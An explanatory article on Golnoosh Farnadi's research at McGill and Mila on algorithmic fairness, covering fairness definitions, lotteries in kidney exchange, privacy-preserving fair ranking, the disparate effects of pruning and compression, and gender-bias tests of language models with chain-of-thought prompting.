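# Golnoosh Farnadi's research on fair and trustworthy AI at McGill and Mila

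## Who is Golnoosh Farnadi, and what does fairness mean in her work?

Golnoosh Farnadi is a computer scientist in Montreal who works on algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated systems treat people unequally and how to reduce that inequality. She is an assistant professor at McGill University and a core academic member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, where she founded the EQUAL lab. Much of the field deals with software that learns from past records and repeats the discrimination in them. In an interview with Davidson (2021), *Reducing discrimination and bias in AI*, Farnadi gave the example of a recruitment tool at Amazon. The tool learned from résumés from a ten-year period when men held most technical jobs, and it rated women lower.

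### From personality prediction to fairness

Farnadi comes from Iran and studied computer science at Shahid Beheshti University there, then at Delft in the Netherlands. In 2017 she completed a joint doctorate at KU Leuven and Ghent University in Belgium, with a dissertation on predicting personality traits from social media. She told McCabe (2025), in *An ecosystem for AI collaboration*, that her model used what people wrote on Facebook, the pages they liked and shared, and the images they uploaded. She knew that it made mistakes. For example, it might class an outgoing person who didn't post much as shy.

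Then companies that wanted to automate hiring began to contact her. An error that matters little in a dissertation can lose an applicant a job. Farnadi described the episode to McCabe as "a turning point in my career", and she told Davidson she was disappointed to see people use research in ways she considered unethical. At the end of her doctorate she wrote a chapter on the harms of AI, including discrimination and bias, and changed her subject. Mila's *Making AI fairer* (2023) dates her work on trustworthy machine learning from 2017.

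Farnadi spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Santa Cruz. From 2018 to 2020, she held a fellowship from IVADO, a Quebec AI research consortium, at Université de Montréal and Mila, where she worked on fairness in sequences of decisions whose outcomes are uncertain. In November 2020, she joined HEC Montréal, a business school, as an assistant professor of decision sciences.

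### Posts and funding

Farnadi moved from HEC Montréal to McGill in 2023. In March, Mila still described her as a professor at HEC. By 4 December she was co-director of the new McGill Collaborative for AI & Society (McCAIS) and was hosting its launch event (McGill University, *McGill Collaborative for AI & Society (McCAIS) Launch Event*, 2023). McCAIS is a network of McGill researchers from different faculties who work on AI.

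In October 2026, McGill University announced in *Elsa Vasseur appointed McCAIS Co-Director* that Vasseur, a professor of animal science, had succeeded Farnadi as co-director. The university credited Farnadi with leading an initiative that builds ethics teaching into computer science classes. She remains in the collaborative's leadership group, according to McGill's *McCAIS Co-Directors*. As of late November 2026, Mila's profile page, *Golnoosh Farnadi*, still lists her as an adjunct professor at Université de Montréal and a visiting faculty researcher at Google, in addition to her positions at McGill and Mila.

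She also holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, appoints these chairs to attract AI researchers to Canada and keep them there, as part of the national AI strategy. The chair came with one million dollars over five years, as HEC Montréal reported in *A Canada CIFAR Chair in Artificial Intelligence is granted to Golnoosh Farnadi* (2021). Farnadi said at the time that the money would give her the freedom to hire students and form a research group. CIFAR renewed the chair in 2025.

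Google has hosted her and paid for part of her research. Her *Honors and Awards* page lists Google awards in 2021, 2022 and 2023, the last for inclusion research, and a 2021 Facebook award for privacy technology. The 2021 Google award supported a project on fairness in "decision-focused" deep learning, according to Mila's *Golnoosh Farnadi receives Google AI 2021 Research Scholar Award*. Both companies have a commercial interest in her subject. Facebook's parent company, Meta, makes the Llama language models, and her group has tested some of them for leaks of private information.

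The EQUAL lab ("EQuity & EQuality Using AI and Learning algorithms") had three postdoctoral researchers, seven doctoral students and five master's students in the autumn of 2025, according to its web page. Five of the doctoral students had a second supervisor, and most of the lab's papers are joint work. The lab studies fairness, privacy, robustness and explainability, including how shrinking a model or adding privacy protection affects its fairness. Its recent papers deal largely with language models.

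### Three definitions of fairness

Anti-discrimination law is one of the main reasons why people care about fairness in automated decisions, Farnadi told Davidson, but legal definitions are hard to turn into mathematics. Researchers therefore use many definitions, and choose among them by context. Most start from a sensitive attribute, meaning a characteristic such as race or gender by which an auditor groups people to check for unequal treatment. Group fairness requires some statistic to be equal, or close, across those groups. Two versions of it come up constantly:

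- Demographic parity requires equal approval rates. For groups X and Y, P(approved | X) = P(approved | Y).
- Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among the people who deserve approval. In lending these are the applicants who would repay, so P(approved | would repay, X) = P(approved | would repay, Y).

Equal opportunity and demographic parity can conflict when the groups have different base rates, here the share of applicants who would repay. Suppose 100 people from each group apply for a loan, and 80 in X would repay but 40 in Y would. A lender with perfect foresight approves exactly those people. Equal opportunity holds because everyone who would repay gets a loan in both groups. Demographic parity fails because the approval rates are 80% for X and 40% for Y.

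If the lender approves the 60 safest people from each group, demographic parity holds. But 20 people in X who would have repaid are denied loans, so the approval rate among good borrowers in X is 60/80, or 75%. In Y that rate is 100%, and 20 people get loans on which they will default.

A lender can meet both requirements at once, but only by making mistakes. Let *t* be the share of good borrowers who get a loan, the same in both groups, and let *f*<sub>X</sub> and *f*<sub>Y</sub> be the shares of bad borrowers who get one. Equal approval rates then mean

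0.8*t* + 0.2*f*<sub>X</sub> = 0.4*t* + 0.6*f*<sub>Y</sub>.

If the lender approves every good borrower (*t* = 1) and no bad borrower in X (*f*<sub>X</sub> = 0), then *f*<sub>Y</sub> must be 2/3. Eighty people in each group then get loans, and 40 of the 80 in Y default, which hurts both them and the bank. Refusing everyone also satisfies the equation.

The choice of criterion depends partly on why the base rates differ. Equal opportunity takes the repayment figures as given, so if those figures result from past discrimination, a lender can satisfy the criterion and still perpetuate the old disadvantage. Farnadi told HEC Montréal that automated systems discriminate mainly because their training data so often reflect society's inequalities.

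Group statistics also hide differences within a group. A lender could equalise approval rates between men and women and still treat Black women worse than white women. Individual fairness instead requires that people who are alike in the ways relevant to a decision be treated similarly. In the standard formulation, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published in 2012, the difference between the decisions for any two people must be no larger than the difference between the people: D(M(*x*), M(*y*)) ≤ d(*x*, *y*), where M is the decision rule and D and d are measures of distance.

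The definition therefore depends on the similarity measure d, and no single d suits every purpose. Farnadi explained to Mila that what makes two job applicants similar has little to do with what makes two patients similar. Whatever d is chosen, individual fairness only compares people with one another and sets no minimum for how well anyone must fare. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, imagines a system that recommends rejecting every applicant to a college. It treats similar people the same, but the applicants who could have succeeded there have a legitimate complaint.

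### Why decisions need their own fairness

Most research on fairness in machine learning deals with predictions, such as how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. CIFAR's profile page, *Golnoosh Farnadi*, describes her research as an attempt to extend this work to the decisions that people or programs make with those predictions. Operations research, the mathematics of allocating limited resources, has its own methods for making fair decisions, but they are often deterministic, giving the same answer every time, and make little use of data. Farnadi aims to combine the two approaches.

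Kidney exchange shows why the decision matters separately from the prediction, because the basic version of the problem has no prediction to correct. A patient with kidney failure may have a relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. Exchange programs in countries including Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United Kingdom let such pairs trade donors. If donor 1 suits patient 2 and donor 2 suits patient 1, the two pairs can swap. Three pairs can trade in a ring, and an altruistic donor with no patient of their own can start a chain. Each donor has only one kidney to give, so the exchanges in a plan cannot overlap. Software called a solver searches for a plan, usually one with as many transplants as possible.

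Often many plans reach the same maximum. In *Individual Fairness in Kidney Exchange Programs*, a 2021 AAAI paper, Farnadi, William St-Arnaud, Behrouz Babaki and Margarida Carvalho pointed out that the choice among these plans then depends on accidents such as the order in which patients were entered and how the optimisation was programmed. Farnadi, St-Arnaud and Babaki contributed equally to the paper.

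For example, a pool might have three patient–donor pairs, where A can swap with B or C, but B and C cannot swap with each other. Either swap gives the maximum of two transplants. A solver that always returns the A–B plan always gives B a kidney and never gives C one. If the program lists both plans and tosses a coin, B and C each have a half chance. A still always gets a transplant and the total is still two, but B and C now share the risk of going without.

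An even draw is not always the best one. The paper's small example has three optimal plans, which cover patients 1, 2 and 3; patients 2, 3 and 4; and patients 3, 4 and 6. (Number 5 is an altruistic donor.) With equal weights, patients 1 and 6 each have a one-in-three chance of being covered, since each appears in only one plan. A coin toss between the first and third plans gives every patient at least a one-in-two chance.

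After listing the plans, the method chooses their weights by one of three fairness criteria. Maxmin makes the lowest individual chance as high as possible. The other two make the patients' chances as close as possible to their average, measured either by the sum of the absolute deviations (L1) or by the square root of the sum of their squares (L2). Computers can solve all three as standard linear or convex optimisation problems. None of them uses a measure of similarity between patients, so in effect all patients in the pool count as alike, which is a rather strong reading of individual fairness.

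### What the experiments found

Listing all the optimal plans is the hard part, since even counting them is intractable in general, including when only two-way swaps are allowed. Farnadi and her co-authors compared several approaches. One uses an ordinary solver to find an optimal plan, adds a constraint that forbids that plan, and repeats until no optimal plan remains. Another uses constraint programming, which builds plans piece by piece and abandons a partial plan as soon as it breaks a rule. For this approach, they wrote a specialised routine that tracks which exchanges are still possible and computes an upper limit on the transplants they could yield. When the limit falls below the known maximum, the search backs up.

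They tested the approaches on 600 compatibility graphs, half from a US dataset and half from a Canadian one, with 20 to 70 participants in each. The forbid-and-repeat approach handled graphs of up to 40 participants. The specialised routine handled some with 70, but could not finish within 30 minutes on half of the larger graphs. For those, they used a quick fallback search for a smaller set of plans that together include every patient who appears in any optimal plan.

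Canadian graphs with 20 participants had an average of 35 plans tied for optimal, and those with 70 had 616,120. Many of these plans differ only in who gives to whom, and Farnadi and her coauthors proved that keeping one plan for each distinct set of patients loses nothing under their criteria. That still left an average of 2,750 plans for the largest Canadian graphs and 10,953 for the largest American ones. Real programs often break ties with further rules, such as preferring plans with more separate cycles, but those rules still left thousands of plans tied.

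The usual practice is to take the first plan the solver returns, but in the larger graphs this left the worst-off patient with a chance of selection that approached zero. The lotteries raised that chance substantially. The even draw did well on several criteria and needs no second optimisation. Changing the solver's random seed, a simpler way to try to get different plans, produced the same plan every time.

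The paper also compares the lottery with a group-fairness rule that reserves as many transplants as possible for hard-to-match patients, whose immune systems would reject most donors' kidneys. These are the averages for the US graphs with 70 participants:

| | First plan returned | Lottery (L2) | Group-fairness rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hard-to-match patients who get a kidney | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
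| Number of transplants | 24.33 | 24.33 | 23.67 |
| Inequality of chances (log scale, lower is better) | 15.80 | 12.11 | 15.58 |

Because the lottery draws only from optimal plans, it did not reduce the number of transplants. It also made almost no difference to hard-to-match patients. Its 0.03 gain over the first plan was small compared with the spread between graphs, which was about 0.17, and at some other sizes the lottery's result was 0.01 lower. A program has to prioritize that group deliberately to help it. The group-fairness rule did this, but it resulted in about two-thirds of a transplant fewer per graph.

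### What a lottery cannot repair

A draw among optimal plans doesn't help a patient who appears in none of them. Suppose A, B and C can trade in a ring, for three transplants, and D can only swap with A, for two. The ring is the only optimal plan, so D has no chance of a transplant. The proposed remedy is to admit plans that fall slightly short of the maximum. If the program accepts one transplant fewer, the swap between A and D enters the lottery and D has a chance. With an even draw between the two plans, the expected number of transplants drops from 3 to 2.5.

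On the 70-participant graphs, about 12% of patients were in no optimal plan. Only 1% of those were hard to match, so the excluded patients are mostly not the ones medical priority rules are meant to protect. Allowing plans one transplant short of the maximum put 98 to 99% of all patients, and the same share of hard-to-match patients, in at least one plan. Allowing plans three short included everyone. However, being in at least one plan is much less than having an equal chance, and the number of plans rises sharply, from 164 to 213,250 for one graph size.

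St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2022) extended the idea to lotteries over every feasible plan, optimal or not. This makes explicit the trade-off between the expected number of transplants and a fairness score. They compared several scores, including one based on John Rawls's theory of justice, which puts the worst-off first. More recently, Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026) eased the computing problem in *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*. They showed how to build fair lotteries by calling an ordinary solver a manageable number of times (polynomial in the size of the problem), without needing a complete list of plans.

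Even with the lottery, patients with certain blood types remain easier to match because they are compatible with more donors, as *Fairness in Graph-Theoretical Optimization Problems* (2023) notes in an example inspired by the 2021 paper. The fairness criteria also leave out medical urgency, although a program can include it in the rules that define an optimal plan before the draw. The experiments cover a single round, but real pools change as patients join, leave and get sicker. Farnadi and colleagues left open whether repeated lotteries would keep the most disadvantaged patients from accumulating in the pool.

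## Can a model stay fair when it is made private or smaller?

Developers often change a model for reasons unrelated to fairness, such as protecting users' privacy or fitting the model on a phone. Farnadi's group has studied how these changes affect fairness. Privacy complicates fairness even before training, because an auditor who checks whether a system treats groups equally has to know who belongs to which group, and many people would rather not reveal that.

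### Fairness checks on hidden data

The group's work on this problem combines two techniques. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change what a computation reveals. A randomised computation F is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and any set S of possible results,

P(F(D) ∈ S) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · P(F(D′) ∈ S).

One person's data can raise the probability of a result by at most about 11% when ε = 0.1, but can multiply it by up to 2.7 when ε = 1. Programmers usually meet the limit by adding random noise, and a smaller ε requires more noise.

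Secure multi-party computation lets several servers calculate with data that none of them can read. Suppose two users have scores of 4 and 3, and only the last digit of any sum counts. One user splits 4 into the shares 7 and 7, and the other splits 3 into 1 and 2. Server A gets 7 and 1, which add up to 8. Server B gets 7 and 2, which add up to 9. The servers then add 8 and 9 to get 17, whose last digit is the correct total, 7, but neither server has received either user's score.

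Sun, Pentyala and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserving Fair Item Ranking*, used both techniques on recommendation lists. People look mostly at the top of a list, so an item slightly less relevant than its rival can get far less attention. The fairness goal is that each item's total attention across many users' lists (A) should match its total relevance (R). Unfairness is the sum of |A − R| over all items. A central server could correct the lists easily, but it would see everyone's preferences. Instead, the users' devices take turns:

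1. The device scores how relevant each item is to its user.
2. The servers, which hold the running totals in shares, compute A − R for each item. They jointly generate noise that no single server knows, add it, and send the result to the device.
3. The device reorders its list to shrink the gaps, while keeping at least 80% of the original ranking quality.
4. The device splits its new attention and relevance figures into shares, and the servers add them to the totals.

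Without the noise in step 2, the second user would receive the first user's data almost directly.

In tests on music, book and film ratings, ranking quality stayed above the 80% limit at every privacy level. This was guaranteed, because step 3 requires the limit to be met and each device has its own user's true scores. The lists were fairer than uncorrected ones, but graphs from Sun and colleagues show that stricter privacy reduced this improvement.

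The noise can be much larger than the true figures. With 100 items and 3,000 users, the servers answer 300,000 queries and must divide ε among them. At ε = 1, the noise on each item's figure averages 300,000 in size, while the true figure cannot exceed 3,000. The reordering is then close to random within the quality limit, although random reordering also spreads attention. The experiments went up to ε = 100,000, where the noise is small but the formal privacy guarantee is very weak.

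*PrivFairFL* (Pentyala, Neophytou and colleagues, 2022) applies the same techniques to federated learning, in which devices train a shared model on their own data and send back only model updates. In one version, the servers count the examples for each combination of group and outcome, add noise, and publish weights that give rare combinations more influence in training. The other version trains the model, then sets a separate decision threshold for each group.

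On an advertising dataset with ε = 1, the weights reduced the gap between the groups' true positive rates (the measure behind equal opportunity) from 0.089 to 0.018, and the thresholds reduced it to 0.008. Accuracy went from 85.0% to 83.6% with the weights and to 85.2% with the thresholds. Computing the thresholds took two servers about 12 hours, even though neither of the paper's test datasets had more than 109 participants. Computing the weights took a tenth of a second.

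Privacy noise can make a model more or less fair. On a film dataset, private training with no fairness correction reduced the gap from 0.081 to 0.026, which was better than the 0.042 achieved with weights. On the advertising data, it made another measure, based on the ratio between the groups' true positive rates, four times worse. Tran, Kim and colleagues note in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) that several earlier studies found private training affects groups unequally. Small groups are especially vulnerable because an error of 10 is 1% of a count of 1,000 but half of a count of 20.

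### Why pruning hurts some groups more

Making a model smaller can also hurt small groups. Pruning removes some of a neural network's weights, usually those closest to zero. Tran and colleagues pruned a network that classifies faces by ethnicity, using the UTKFace dataset. Accuracy for white people, who make up 42% of the data, held steady or rose. Accuracy for the group labelled "Others", 7% of the data, was lower to begin with and fell sharply as pruning increased.

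They explain this with an upper limit on how much a group's loss, the error score that training tries to minimise, can grow:

increase in loss for group *a* ≤ ‖g<sub>a</sub>‖ · ‖Δθ‖ + ½ λ<sub>a</sub> · ‖Δθ‖² + smaller terms.

Here Δθ is the change that pruning makes to the weights. The gradient g<sub>a</sub> measures how steeply the group's loss changes as the weights change, and λ<sub>a</sub> measures how quickly that slope changes.

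Training ends when the gradient for the whole dataset is about zero, so the groups' gradients cancel out. With 900 people in group X and 100 in group Y, 900g<sub>X</sub> + 100g<sub>Y</sub> = 0, so Y's average gradient is nine times as large as X's. The same change to the weights can therefore harm Y more. The λ term tends to be large for groups with many members near the boundary between two classes, where a small change can flip a prediction. The formula gives only an upper limit, so it shows which groups are at risk but not how much each will lose.

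### Limiting the excess accuracy gap

To reduce the harm, Tran and colleagues changed the training so that the pruned model's loss would be similar for every group. In *Balancing Act*, Hashemizadeh, Ramirez, Farnadi and colleagues (2023) objected that this method ignores how well the original model served each group, and that it controls loss when people care about accuracy.

Their measure, the excess accuracy gap, is the accuracy a group loses through pruning minus the accuracy lost on the dataset as a whole. Suppose overall accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, and one group's falls from 88% to 80%. The losses are 3 and 8 points, so the group's excess gap is 5 points. A group that loses less than the dataset as a whole has a negative gap.

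The measure compares a pruned model with the original. If the original was right 95% of the time for one group and 70% for another, a pruned model with 93% and 68% has no excess gap, because both groups lost two points. Hashemizadeh and colleagues chose this comparison to isolate the harm that pruning adds, so a model can pass their test and still be much less accurate for one group than for another.

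After pruning, developers normally retrain the remaining weights to recover some accuracy, a step called fine-tuning. The paper's method minimizes the loss during this step while keeping every group's excess gap at or below a chosen tolerance, such as 2 points. The gap has no lower limit, so a group may do much better than average. A lower limit would leave very few acceptable models, and noisy estimates would make them hard to find.

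Each group *g* has a multiplier, λ<sub>g</sub>, which sets how strongly the training favours that group. (It is unrelated to the λ<sub>a</sub> above.) All multipliers start at zero, and at every training step

λ<sub>g</sub> ← max(0, λ<sub>g</sub> + η · (excess gap of *g* − tolerance)),

where η is a step size. With a tolerance of 2 points and an excess gap of 5, the multiplier grows by 3η at each step, and the training puts more and more weight on the group. Once the gap drops below 2, the multiplier shrinks again, eventually to zero.

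Adjusting the network's weights requires a useful gradient, which accuracy doesn't provide. A tiny change to a weight usually flips no predictions, so accuracy stays flat and then jumps. Hashemizadeh and colleagues instead adjust the weights using the group's excess increase in loss, which changes smoothly. They update the multipliers using the actual accuracy figures, so the tolerance is still expressed in terms of accuracy.

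Small groups also make accuracy hard to estimate during training. Training uses small batches, and if a batch has only two members of a group, the group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The method therefore keeps a buffer for each group that records whether the model was right on the group's most recent examples. A longer buffer gives steadier estimates, but more of its entries come from older versions of the model. The extra computation is negligible.

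### Results in training and on new images

The experiments used two sets of face photographs, FairFace and UTKFace, and a set of small pictures, CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes such as animals and vehicles. Each CIFAR-100 class served as a group, which tested whether the method could handle 100 limits at once. Sparsity was 99% for FairFace and between 85% and 95% for the other two sets. The comparison methods included ordinary fine-tuning and the equal-loss method of Tran and colleagues, to which Hashemizadeh and colleagues added their own buffers.

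The table gives the worst group's excess accuracy gap in percentage points, averaged over five runs:

| Dataset, groups and sparsity | Data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Equal loss | Excess-gap limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, race, 99% | Training | 2.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| | Test | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| UTKFace, race and gender, 90% | Training | 10.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| | Test | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| UTKFace, race and gender, 92.5% | Training | 30.7 | 8.6 | 2.3 |
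| | Test | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-100, class, 92.5% | Training | 3.0 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| | Test | 14.3 | 13.3 | 13.8 |

On the training images, the new method met its tolerance in every row of the table (3 points for UTKFace and 2 for the others). It lost little accuracy. On UTKFace at 90% sparsity, training accuracy fell from 98.1% to 96.2%. Test accuracy was 80.2%, slightly above the 79.6% from ordinary fine-tuning.

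Most of the benefit disappeared on new images. The UTKFace improvement from 3.1 to 2.3 points is within the variation between runs (0.5 points for ordinary fine-tuning and 1.0 for the new method). On CIFAR-100, the worst class lost 13.8 points more than average on test images, about seven times the tolerance, and the equal-loss method did slightly better. Hashemizadeh and colleagues report that none of the methods they tested, including their own, removed the disparity on unseen data. They believe they were the first to document this failure, and they advise anyone deploying a pruned model to take it into account.

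Memorisation is a likely reason. The pruned CIFAR-100 networks correctly classified more than 99% of their training images but only about 65% of the test images. When a network makes almost no mistakes on its training data, the gaps between classes there will be small, even if they are large on test data. Chance probably inflates the test figures too. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so a single image changes a class's accuracy by a full percentage point, and the worst of the 100 class results would look bad even if pruning hurt every class equally.

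Developers often keep the version of a model from the point in training when overall test accuracy was highest. On UTKFace at 90% sparsity, this gave the best test accuracy, 81.0%, but raised the worst excess gap on test images to 6.9 points.

A regulator who accepted the training figures as proof of fairness would therefore approve models that treat new people unequally. In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) study a related weakness in fairness audits, though not pruning. Group-fairness scores can change sharply from one sample to the next, and more so when the population changes. Their method computes the worst score over all populations within a set distance of the observed data, and they prove guarantees for samples of limited size. On standard benchmarks, its assessments were more stable than the usual scores.

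### Compressed language models

*Balancing Act* dealt only with image classifiers. For language models, studies disagree on whether compression makes bias worse. Some found larger disparities between groups after pruning, while one from 2022 found less toxic and stereotyped text. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) suggests that pruning may do both, reducing harmful text because the model writes worse in general and increasing disparities because it discards weights that hold knowledge about minorities.

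*UniComp* (2026) compares pruning with quantization, which stores each weight less precisely, and with distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. How well a compressed model kept its general performance did not predict its reliability. Fairness and truthfulness varied more than robustness.

Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026), in *Debias-SparseGPT*, tried to prevent the harm during pruning itself. They started from SparseGPT, an existing method that removes weights from each layer of a language model and adjusts the rest so that the layer's output on sample texts changes as little as possible. They added pairs of sentences that differ only in the group mentioned, such as a claim that women can't drive and the same claim about men. If W is a layer's original weights, Ŵ the pruned ones, and X₀ and X₁ the inputs from the two sentences, the method minimises

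½‖WX₀ − ŴX₀‖² + ½‖WX₁ − ŴX₁‖² + ‖W(X₀ − X₁) − Ŵ(X₀ − X₁)‖².

The last term penalises any change in how differently the layer treats the two sentences. As in *Balancing Act*, the original model is the baseline, so the formula has no term for bias that model already had.

One of their bias tests, UnQover, asks questions that the text gives no basis for answering, and scores the abstention rate, here the share on which the model chooses the answer "not stated". For the model Qwen-2.5-7B, the rate was 73.2% before pruning. Afterwards it was:

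| Weights removed | SparseGPT | Debias-SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in every block of 4 | 70.6% | 74.4% |
| Half, anywhere in a layer | 78.4% | 80.4% |
| 2 in every block of 4 | 28.5% | 24.9% |
| 2 in every block of 4, with general dialogues added to the sample texts | 42.5% | 47.3% |

The two middle rows have the same sparsity, 50%, but very different results, so the share of weights removed is a poor predictor of the harm. Some graphics chips can run a model faster when weights are removed in a fixed pattern of two in every four, which raised Qwen's speed from 28 to 73 tokens (word fragments) per second. But the pattern also lowered the abstention rate to below the 33% expected from random guessing. With this pattern, the new method did worse than plain SparseGPT on UnQover, though better on a second bias test. Adding more varied sample texts helped both methods but left them far below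 the original model.

Results also depended on the model. Llama-3.1-8B had an abstention rate of 30.1% before pruning. With a quarter of its weights removed, the rate was 35.6% using SparseGPT and 60.5% using the new method. Proskurina and colleagues suspect that Llama had more room to change because its answers were less certain initially. They tested nine models, all in English.

### Later work from Farnadi's group

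Farnadi's group applied part of the *Balancing Act* approach to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to fine-tune a large model with less computation. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and learns a correction to them as the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 1,000 × 1,000 weights and a rank of 8, this means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million, although the final model is no smaller than before.

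Sukumaran, Romero-Sorian and colleagues (2024), in *FairLoRA*, added a penalty that grows when the loss differs between groups:

total = L + λ · Σ<sub>g</sub> (L<sub>g</sub> − average of the groups' losses)²,

where L is the overall loss, L<sub>g</sub> the loss for group *g*, and λ the strength of the penalty. Unlike the limits in *Balancing Act*, a penalty comes with no stated tolerance, so a developer can't say in advance how large a gap will remain. In tests on three image datasets, the penalty usually improved both fairness and performance compared with plain LoRA. It did about as well as, or better than, fine-tuning all the weights with the same penalty. Sukumaran and colleagues found no consistent pattern of LoRA itself harming particular groups more than full fine-tuning does.

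*Low-Rank Adaptation Secretly Imitates Differentially Private SGD*, another paper on Mila's list of Farnadi's publications, makes that result a little surprising. It shows mathematically that LoRA behaves much like training with noisy gradients, the usual way to make training private, and that it gives some protection against attempts to find out whose data a model learned from. LoRA might therefore be expected to harm some groups more than others, as private training does. But the two papers cover different kinds of models, so they don't settle whether LoRA has this effect.

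None of the newest papers on Mila's page in October 2026 are about pruning or quantization. Several are about privacy, but they deal with what language models reveal in conversation. *Loose Lips*, for example, tested seven open models on 4,410 dialogues between two AI agents that held sensitive information. More capable models leaked more of it, and leakage rose up to threefold when the conversation went from one turn to six.

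## How does her group test language models for bias, and what reduces it?

Farnadi's group often tests language models with questions that can't be answered from the information given. A model counts as biased if it names a woman or a man anyway and mostly picks the one who fits the stereotype. One proposed remedy is chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out reasoning steps before it answers. Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether this reduces or amplifies social bias. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) tested how it affects gender bias and looked for changes inside the models.

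### Five models and four benchmarks

They chose five models whose weights anyone can download: Llama-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen-7B, Qwen-32B and QwQ. The numbers are sizes in billions of weights. QwQ is about as large as Qwen-32B, but its developers trained it specifically to reason.

The questions came from four English benchmarks. BBQ supplied 2,836, SocioEconomicQA about 2,060, CrowS-Pairs 262 and StereoSet 255. In one BBQ question, only a woman and a man have stayed behind after an event, and the model must choose who was acting irrationally. The options are the woman, the man and "can't be determined". SocioEconomicQA consists of direct questions without a scene, such as whether women or men consistently miss bill payments. In CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, the model must choose the more accurate of two sentences, such as one with a male CEO and one with a female CEO.

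SocioEconomicQA grew out of the group's earlier work. In *Understanding Intrinsic Socioeconomic Biases in Large Language Models*, Arzaghi, Carichon and Farnadi (2024) built nearly a million sentences with a blank that a model could fill with words for rich or poor, and measured how much of the probability went to the "poor" words. For the model Falcon, this share was 0.80 for "woman", 0.47 for "man" and 0.60 for neutral terms such as "people". Combinations of characteristics produced a wider range, from 0.24 for "common-law white man" to 0.87 for "widowed Indigenous woman". Pearman and colleagues used a later version with multiple-choice questions.

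In all four benchmarks the correct answer is always the third option, so a model's accuracy is its abstention rate. The second measure is a bias score:

bias score = (stereotyped answers − anti-stereotyped answers) / all questions.

If a model gives 20 stereotyped and 5 anti-stereotyped answers to 100 questions and abstains on the other 75, its score is 0.15. A score of zero means that the model gives equal numbers of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers.

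### Mixed results

The table shows abstention rates in percent, first with the ordinary prompt and then with chain-of-thought prompting:

| Model | BBQ | SocioEconomicQA | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 43 → 76 | 22 → 31 | 32 → 40 | 46 → 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 64 → 95 | 65 → 79 | 60 → 60 | 69 → 83 |
| Qwen-7B | 98 → 97 | 95 → 93 | 82 → 75 | 71 → 74 |
| Qwen-32B | 99.9 → 99.9 | 97 → 93 | 78 → 69 | 92 → 90 |
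| QwQ | 97 → 99 | 85 → 68 | 64 → 64 | 78 → 77 |

Chain-of-thought prompting helped Llama and Mistral, which had the most room to improve on BBQ. For the other three models, it mostly made little difference or lowered their rates. A model could abstain more often and still become more lopsided in the answers it did give. On StereoSet, Llama's bias score rose from 0.15 to 0.20.

Some of these figures are uncertain because a second table in the paper's appendix gives much larger drops for the two Qwen2.5 models (Qwen-7B and Qwen-32B). In that table, for example, Qwen-7B's rate on BBQ falls from 95% to 55%. The paper does not explain the difference. The two tables agree closely for Llama and Mistral, and for QwQ on SocioEconomicQA.

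Some of the bias scores don't match the stated formula. The main table gives Qwen-32B a score of −1 on BBQ, the most anti-stereotyped score possible, although the model abstained on 99.9% of the questions. The formula would give −1 only if the model gave an anti-stereotyped answer to every question. The Qwen and QwQ scores make sense only if they exclude abstentions, in which case this −1 is based on about three answers.

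The choice of denominator changes the conclusion for QwQ on SocioEconomicQA. Its published score barely changes, from 0.690 to 0.698. But the appendix shows that stereotyped answers rose from 13% to 27% of all questions and anti-stereotyped ones from 2% to 5%. With those figures, the stated formula gives an increase from 0.10 to 0.22. QwQ answered twice as often as before, and favored stereotyped answers about as strongly when it did.

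### Is the bias still inside the model?

Pearman and colleagues then looked at attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier words as it processes each new one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights. For each head, the researchers compared the weight on the stereotyped option (A<sub>s</sub>) with the weight on the anti-stereotyped one (A<sub>a</sub>) and added up, over all positions in the text,

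(A<sub>s</sub> + A<sub>a</sub>) · log(A<sub>s</sub> / A<sub>a</sub>).

Weights of 0.3 and 0.1 contribute about 0.44. Swapping them gives −0.44, and equal weights give zero.

They report this analysis for the Qwen models and QwQ on StereoSet, where errors were common enough to compare. When a model gave a stereotyped answer, its attention favoured the stereotyped words, and the reverse held for anti-stereotyped answers. When a model abstained, there was little imbalance. The largest differences appeared in a few clusters of attention heads. Chain-of-thought prompting made attention more balanced overall but did not consistently reduce the differences in those clusters. The researchers computed the scores after adding the model's chosen answer to the text, so the pattern can't show that attention caused the choice.

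The next test trained small neural networks, called probes, to predict from a model's hidden states (the numbers it computes at each layer) whether its answer was stereotyped, anti-stereotyped or an abstention. Most probes did this well, even in layers where attention showed little imbalance. A probe on layer 20 of Qwen-7B correctly predicted every answer in its StereoSet test without chain-of-thought prompting and 85% with it. For Qwen-32B, probe accuracy was often higher with chain-of-thought prompting. These StereoSet tests had only about 40 questions each.

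The probes don't establish Pearman and colleagues' conclusion that gender bias remains embedded in the hidden states and that chain-of-thought prompting corrects it only superficially. A model's hidden states must carry information about its answer for the model to give that answer. According to the appendix, the probes even read the hidden state at the answer itself, after the model had chosen. Their success may show only that the choice can be read from that state.

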